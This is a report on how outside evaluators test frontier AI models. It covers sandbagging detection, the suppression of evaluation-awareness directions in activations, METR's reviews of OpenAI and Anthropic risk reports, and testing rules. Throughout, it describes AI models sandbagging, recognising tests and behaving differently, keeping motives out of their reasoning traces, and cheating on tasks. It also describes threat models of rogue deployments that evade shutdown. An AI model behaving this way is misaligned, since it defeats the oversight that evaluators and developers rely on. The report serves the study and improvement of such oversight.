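Extra time was less help in detecting sandbagging in the auditing game. The blue team had twice as many hours in phase one as in phase two, yet it caught Cedar only after it was allowed to train the models. By then it had also had longer to think about them, but nobody had told it its phase-one results, and the evidence that changed its mind about Cedar came from training. Time was most valuable once the team had a method that worked, when more hours would have helped it catch Oak.

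Access to several checkpoints also helps, and developers could easily provide it. Anthropic compared successive checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on around 200 dangerous-capability tasks, looking for any on which the model had become clearly worse during training, as it might if it had started sandbagging halfway through. Anthropic found eight. It could explain six, mostly by refusals and flaws in the tests. After a cursory investigation, it attributed the other two, both about weapons, to harmless variation.

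Anthropic also had another model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging and found no explicit cases. It conceded that both checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions. An outside evaluator with one checkpoint and a week to test it could run only the transcript check.

To reduce evaluation awareness, an evaluator could make scenarios more realistic by using records of real work and removing details that look staged. This should help, but the models the UK institute tested could still tell such scenarios from real use when asked. Evaluators would also have to keep improving their scenarios as models improved.

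### How far white-box methods can help

Apollo Research argues that evaluators now have to assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It wants them to have at least access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards, along with activations. If a developer uses a tool to reduce awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants external evaluators to get an equivalent one. Apollo would benefit from these changes, but it has good evidence that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough. In one analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found awareness in the model's reasoning 0.8% of the time and unspoken signs of it in the activations 6.5% of the time.

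For example, Anthropic researchers studying Opus 4.6 recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". Then they suppressed that direction while the model ran and checked whether the model behaved worse. They also suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any interference would have the same effect.

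Suppressing one of the four awareness directions clearly changed the model's behaviour. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by complying with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research. Two tests of practical biology knowledge showed no significant change, so they gave no sign of sandbagging. These results are more reassuring than similar results from an ordinary test, because the researchers had made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

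Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness of testing in the blackmail scenario. Suppressing awareness of testing nearly eliminated spoken mentions of it, but unspoken awareness fell only from very high to fairly high.

That measurement is shaky because it depends heavily on the oracle's error rate. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any of them suggested awareness. If the oracle were wrong about only 2% of tokens, independently of one another, it would still flag about 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The true error rate could be much lower than 2%.

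The increase in misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help real users with misuse than the company's tests imply. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model detects malicious requests in real use, so suppressing that check would remove a normal safeguard.

White-box methods are therefore best used alongside other tests, and an evaluator needs to check them on models with known answers before relying on them. The blue team's probes were right about Cedar and wrong about Baobab, and nobody could tell which result was correct until the game was over. But white-box methods do address the difficulty that stopped Apollo in January, which was the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic could suppress that awareness in Opus 4.6 for its own tests, while Apollo's published statement mentions access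 to two checkpoints but no means of suppressing awareness.

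## What developers tell evaluators and what evaluators may publish

Evaluators often need facts that they can't get by testing the model. For example, only the developer knows whether training taught a model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning traces. So evaluators depend on what the developer discloses about training, internal test results and how its staff use the model. They also need the developer's permission to publish some of what they learn, and a developer that shares more secrets has more reason to check what the evaluator writes.

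### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company shared all the key background information METR requested and let it read reasoning traces in some tests.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The estimate fit the long-term trend. METR worried that its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the model properly, but the model never solved at least seven of them, and METR was confident that those failures reflected real limitations.

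A monitor built on o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff also read traces themselves and found that the evaluated model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. It correctly named the METR task it was working on in one run but guessed wrong in others.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or carry out "rogue replication", which means getting the resources to run independently of humans and evading shutdown. METR expected these conclusions to hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

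These conclusions depended partly on assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm. The table gives examples of OpenAI's answers and what could follow if each were wrong.

| What OpenAI asserted | If it were wrong |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Someone might restore abilities that METR's tests had missed |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model might have learned to keep its traces clean |
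| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute | METR might have underestimated the model |
| It had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume | The monitor's failure to find sandbagging would mean less |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | OpenAI's own tests might show a more capable model |
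| It knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's staff might get much more out of the model than METR did |

METR's conclusion about research speed could have held even if some of these answers were wrong. If OpenAI had known a trick that doubled the time horizon, the estimate would have risen to 4 hours 30 minutes. A model that fails half the time on tasks of that length is still very unlikely to make researchers ten times faster.

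The conclusion about sandbagging depended much more on information from OpenAI. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures, and it believed a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the tests. It thought GPT-5 could have done this undetected only if its abilities had jumped or its reasoning traces were much less faithful than expected. After reviewing the background information from OpenAI, METR considered such a jump unlikely. It said this information had given it much more confidence than in its previous pre-deployment evaluations, but the public could not check OpenAI's answers.

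OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR (2025) later wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or takeaways after that review.

METR asked similar questions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. It sent its checklist on 5 November and got answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, four days before it gave OpenAI a preliminary report. OpenAI added that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not do security-critical work without some human oversight. METR accepted all of these answers without verifying them.

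For the same evaluation, METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It had to guess how long OpenAI might have had similar models internally before release, and chose 60 days. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours to be cautious. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in this limit, but METR couldn't say what the information was. The forecast seems to have held, since OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) puts METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 at about 6 hours, or 13 if successes achieved by cheating count.

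### Checking the developer's answers

A developer can give a wrong answer without meaning to mislead anyone. This happened in 2025 when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR sent Anthropic a checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report and later published some information about the problem.

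METR describes this exchange in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). OpenAI had given METR the same kind of assurance about GPT-5, so a similar mistake there could have weakened the evidence against sandbagging. An easy precaution against such mistakes would be to ask the developer how it knows that its assurance is true.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could privately contact the volunteers and other employees. METR had completed only one interview when it published the review. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, but one person could easily be unaware of a problem in another team's work.

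METR published its questions but did not have permission to publish Anthropic's answers. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of training scale that adjusts for better algorithms.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and the evaluator checks them. OpenAI used this approach in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model, so its refusals offer little protection. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

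OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few outside organisations have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments. It therefore asked METR and others to criticise its methods instead of repeating the work. This was a sensible use of their time, but it left OpenAI in control of what they reviewed.

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from the same kind of experiment on o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, involved better elicitation or extra tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

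METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA score could have affected whether OpenAI classed it as "High" risk. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated ProtocolQA scores, reran all the models and added training data that more closely resembled the test.

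OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. It said it decided this through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Although METR could help OpenAI measure the model better, it therefore couldn't check whether the result was below OpenAI's own limit.

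OpenAI's publication review also affected METR's account of this dispute. METR had mentioned differences between the paper's draft and published versions in discussing OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and disclosed that it had. The edit removed evidence about the one urgent request that OpenAI had not fully met, though a company can reasonably want to keep its drafts private.

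### The reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic gave METR more material to review and asked it to judge the redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October, five months after Opus 4 went on sale.

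Anthropic had removed technical details about its training methods, the filtering of training data, the differences between models and the status of its internal research. METR agreed that these details could help competitors and that publishing them would do little for safety. The only set of redactions material to METR's assessment covered how Anthropic had ruled out large jumps in capability between successive models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute, but it did not publish the estimate.

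METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that a model might not need complex reasoning to hide a bad motive, because it could learn during training not to write the motive down. It could learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR still considered this unlikely to lead to significant sabotage risk, given the model's limited abilities. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms in its own report, although METR had added some new ones.

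The review of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, is easier to follow because METR published its assessments of both the original and the revised report. The first version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redacted passages, four removed to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of the five with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

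METR disagreed with Anthropic on two major points. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results, and that the company had very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, but METR recorded its own view as "uncertain". METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident, evidence that no pre-release review could have had.

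After Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its standard training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR kept its two major disagreements and remained uncertain about hidden goals.

METR also asked more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed its view of published results. One answer concerned the test in which Anthropic had told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported, which readers could not have learned from the published score alone. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report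 had undetected faults.

In May, METR reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR explained that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as negative.

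METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

### An assessment of four companies

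In early 2026, METR assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI using six sets of benchmark tasks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

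Some of the most useful evidence was the companies' internal information about how their models work. METR used it to establish that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes monitoring the models' written reasoning much more worthwhile. Even with this much access, METR still relied partly on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

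The terms of publication were better than in METR's earlier work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The company could withhold the evidence behind an embarrassing conclusion, but it had no editorial control over the public report.

### The terms evaluators agree to

OpenAI's account of its external testing includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Publishing them is unusual because one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential. Confidential information also includes the evaluator's own work product and any output from a non-public model. The evaluator may use its work for research and non-commercial publication only with OpenAI's prior written approval.

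The definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version, which are often the versions evaluators test, could therefore stay confidential after the product goes on sale. A separate excerpt exempts results from the generally available version and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

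OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR understood the review of its Codex-Max report to cover only confidentiality and intellectual property. A review for accuracy can easily turn into a dispute over the finding itself. For example, a company might object that what an evaluator called deception was really the model misunderstanding an instruction.

Confidentiality protects the developer, but it also leaves fewer people inside an evaluator who can check the work for mistakes. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. Anthropic initially shared its pilot sabotage report with only a small team at METR, though METR later got permission to share it with the rest of its core staff.

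OpenAI offers to compensate all its external evaluators, through direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. METR turns down payment but accepts free use of models. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Apollo's staff can't work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

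Both policies remove the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but paid evaluators may still want to be hired again, and unpaid ones still need access to the developer's next model. METR says that if it can't resolve a conflict of interest, it will disclose the conflict in any assessment it affects.

The developer usually also chooses the evaluator and sets the scope. It can pick a respected organisation whose methods are unlikely to find a particular problem, or ask a question with a reassuring answer. OpenAI's rules for the gpt-oss review, for instance, excluded any improvement that would take longer than 14 business days. The limit may have been entirely practical, but it ruled out possibly more important work.

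### Whether the terms bias what evaluators publish

The case for bias doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An evaluator who knows that a company must approve the text, and may refuse access next time, has reason to soften a sentence before the company sees it. Nobody would record that as an edit. METR disclosed few edits to these five publications:

| METR's publication | The developer's control | Changes METR disclosed |
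|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 (METR) | OpenAI reviewed it | None to the conclusions or takeaways |
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 (METR) | OpenAI had to approve it | Removed a reference to a confidential draft |
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 (METR) | Anthropic reviewed it | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 (METR) | Anthropic could redact or veto it | Reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
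| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 (METR) | OpenAI had to approve it | None to the conclusions or tone |

METR kept its conclusions in all five cases, and the two edits it described removed confidential details.

Evaluators and their defenders can also point to many published findings that a company would have preferred to keep private. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence about automated research was inadequate and that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey. METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an unusually high rate, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

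Companies sometimes report awkward results themselves. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release, but it still answered correctly. OpenAI also reported Apollo's finding that the model showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, which makes its correct answers much less reassuring.

These examples show that companies allow some criticism to be published, but not how often they block or soften it. For example, if an evaluator has published 17 reports, three of them critical, it may have completed only those 17 evaluations. It may also have completed 20, six of them critical, and a developer blocked three of the critical reports. The published record would be the same in both cases, even though half the critical reports would be missing in the second.

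The published criticism has also done the companies relatively little harm. METR criticised the evidence for Opus 4.6 but agreed each time that the risk was very low, and Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot that Anthropic did not release. Neither forced a company to choose between approving a report and selling a finished model. The models may have been safe enough that no company has faced that choice. But the approval rules would matter most in such a case, and there is little public evidence of how a developer would behave.

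Comparing these reports with others written without a developer's permission would help, but METR's three such reports all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they are weak evidence of how it would write about OpenAI or Anthropic if it weren't bound by their terms. Independent researchers who test released products don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they may lack legal protection and can't see what the developer tells its partners.

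A public list of evaluations would be more useful, provided the evaluator could add an entry before anyone knew the result, because a missing report would then be visible. Anthropic allowed something close to this for the Opus 4.6 sabotage review. It kept a general right to veto publication but, as METR noted, let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people could have asked what had happened to the review. METR could also say whether Anthropic had required redactions, and it wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions.

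## Who is let in: voluntary agreements, refusals and legal rules

Because few laws require outside testing, developers can choose which evaluators get access and whether they get it before release. Developers seldom explain these choices in system cards, so a reader who finds no outside results there has to infer the reason.

### When a system card contains no outside results

Perhaps nobody outside the company tested the model, or an evaluator tested it only after release. It is also possible that an evaluator tested it before release but the developer doesn't name them, or that a known evaluator finished its tests but the results stayed private.

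| Situation | A real case | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No external test | The UK AI Security Institute reportedly got no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | This evaluator could not have influenced the release |
| Test after release | The UK institute got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only once it was public, in 2025 | The findings could lead to fixes but could not delay the launch |
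| Unnamed evaluator | Google credited "third-party external testers" in its updated card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Somebody tested the model, but nobody can judge how well |
| Results withheld | CAISI, the American institute, has tested models that remain unreleased | The developer and the government may know things the public doesn't |

In the Mythos 5.1 case, one evaluator did not test the model, but another outside partner did. Documented cases of models that no outsider tested are harder to find, because companies rarely announce a lack of outside testing.

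A late test can still help customers decide whether to use the model, but a withheld result can't, even if the developer acts on it before the launch.

A developer may also leave out an evaluator because a government asks it to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request. The request may explain why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, though neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately commented on the story.

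### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing, and soon offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told a reporter that there was no model card (Google's name for a system card) because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the model's production launch.

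Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google, by not publishing the card, appeared to have broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part in testing.

Google published its first card 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager" on X, Fortune reported. On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

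In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed around the time of the Seoul summit. The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), quotes Google's pledges to test models "before deploying" them, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate, and to disclose "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved.

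A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments. The spokesperson said the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the UK institute only after 25 March. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outside experts.

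The case against Google is stronger on disclosure than on testing. The words "as appropriate" give a company wide discretion over who tests a model and when, and Google may well have had other experts test the model before its release. But the pledge to say whether governments were involved has no such qualifier in the passage the letter quotes. Google gave a clear answer about the UK institute only after five months and a letter from 60 politicians.

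Google's main defence was that an experimental release isn't a full deployment. A company can reasonably learn from a limited trial before it finishes its paperwork, but this trial was open to hundreds of millions of people, and calling it experimental would not have deterred someone who wanted help with an attack. The letter asked Google to adopt a more common-sense definition of deployment.

In its reply, Google accurately said that the UK institute had checked Gemini 2.5, but most people would have assumed that the check came before the release. Google could have prevented this misreading by including the date on which the institute got access.

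Google disclosed more about its next major model, Gemini 3. When it announced the model in November 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. This addressed two of the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the timing of the government's access and the unnamed testers, although the announcement gave no number of days for the early access.

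### How other developers compare

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI released AI systems in 2025 without publishing safety reports at launch. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later. It said it had tested the tool rigorously. TIME reported in late August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public records of giving outside evaluators access to their models. They are also the easiest to criticise because they publish the most. For example, critics can't object that three working days were too few if a developer doesn't disclose how long an evaluator had.

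Meta gave METR access to an internal model for its risk assessment in early 2026, and Apollo has tested Meta's Muse Spark. But Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the part that deals with external evaluation.

One can infer little about a company from the agreements it has signed. Amazon signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026. xAI signed all three, at least in part, and still left Grok 4 without a safety report for weeks. Knowing which outsiders had access to a company's latest model before the public did is more informative.

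Leading Chinese developers often let anyone download their models, so evaluators can test them without an agreement. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, and CAISI has run DeepSeek models on its own computers. An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model, study its activations, take as long as it likes and publish without asking permission. Almost no evaluator of a closed model has access this good.

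However, all of this comes too late to stop a release. If an evaluator finds that a closed model helps with weapons, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw the product, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and METR and CAISI could not do it.

### Agreements with the American and British institutes

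The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then the institute had renegotiated the first two agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Neither Meta nor Amazon was among the five companies.

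The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and support tests in classified environments. NIST says that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but reports on only a few of them are public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. The centre also had no permanent leader. Its annual funding of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

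Secrecy is justified for some of this work, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the same centre once published a technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology and hacking, so it can publish useful findings without the dangerous details. It could at least publish a list of the models it has tested, with dates, so that readers of a system card could tell whether a missing result was withheld or the test never happened.

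Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The American agreements are voluntary, as is the UK institute's access. During Britain's 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate as it tried to align more closely with the Trump administration.

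When access is voluntary, a developer that sees the institute as a source of free expert help may share more than a regulator could easily demand, including staff time and details of its filters. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But a company can also stop cooperating when it has the most to lose. The American request about British testing suggests that the UK institute depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well.

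### The White House order and accord

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 could lead to longer government tests of some models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the government develops classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

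An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even 30 calendar days would be generous by current standards, since they contain 20 to 22 working days, roughly the minimum the EU code suggests. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the terms of the order. It could also offer none, because the framework is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance before release. It concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

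*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August without disclosing the measures it would use or when companies would start. The text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether the negotiated version still included the 30 days.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. It proposes having federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests. These centres already work with classified material and don't depend on developers for money. The extra step may not fit within a 30-day window, though the Federation thinks the added time is manageable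 because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings.

Under the accord of 29 September, by contrast, each company's "independent external auditor" is to assess whether the company's internal controls work, and a committee of its board is to review the reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the White House gave each company until 31 December 2026 to hire its auditor and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for its technical controls in place.

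The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Their job also differs from testing a model before release. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without ever prompting the model, so "externally audited" does not necessarily mean that somebody independent checked what the model can do. Such an audit would still be useful if the auditor could see internal monitoring and incident records, which are often closed to people who test the finished product.

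Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. It should be clear within the next few months whether all six companies meet a deadline they agreed to.

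### What the EU requires

The EU has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, was published on 10 July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

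The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A signatory can skip this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

To use the first exception, a developer must meet three conditions. It must foresee no way for the new model to cause the harm in question that differs materially from how the older model could. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. And the developer must know of no difference between the models, such as a new architecture or tendency, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The exception would probably cover a cheaper, weaker version of last year's model but not a new flagship that beats its predecessor at hacking.

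The code also lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, but these gains could add up over several releases. Suppose outsiders test a model that scores 60 on a hacking benchmark. The developer then releases five more, each 2 points better than the last, and treats each one as the reference for the next. The newest scores 70, but no outsider has tested any of the five. The safety margin that developers have to allow for uncertainty should help, but regulators would need to compare each new model with the last one that an outsider tested.

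The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is understandable, since few organisations can do this work and several companies may need them in the same month. But the exception also gives developers little reason to offer attractive terms. If every qualified evaluator turned down a three-day test with a strict confidentiality agreement, the developer might be able to claim that it had looked for an evaluator and found none.

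Under the code's strict definition of independence, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. METR probably meets the financial requirement, but its agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions. A regulator could accept that arrangement if the evaluator also sent the regulator its full report.

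Not all developers wanted this much external testing. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", including by the EU's own AI Office. During the drafting, an industry submission objected that giving evaluators enough time, engineering help, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms. It did, but that is a weak argument against changing the norms.

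Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, including through an API or the source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The British and American institutes lack these powers. The Commission has been able to impose the fines on providers of these models since August 2026. Access is meant for checking whether a company has complied or for investigating a serious risk, so the Office will not routinely test every model before launch, but companies negotiating with it know that they can be fined for refusing.

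### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

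A company can comply with SB 53 by reporting that no outsider was involved. The law is still an improvement, because it would make silence about external testing harder to defend. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, it would have prevented Google from waiting 22 days after deployment to publish its first report on the model. It might not have made Google name the testers or say that the UK institute became involved late. Companies must report the "extent" of outside involvement, which could mean a list of organisations with dates or a single vague sentence.

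New York legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Its main requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires companies to give outside evaluators access to their models.

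The table compares the main rules on external testing.

| Rule | Must a developer admit an outsider? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it has signed and neither exception applies | In use, with fines possible under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it must disclose how far evaluators were involved | In force |
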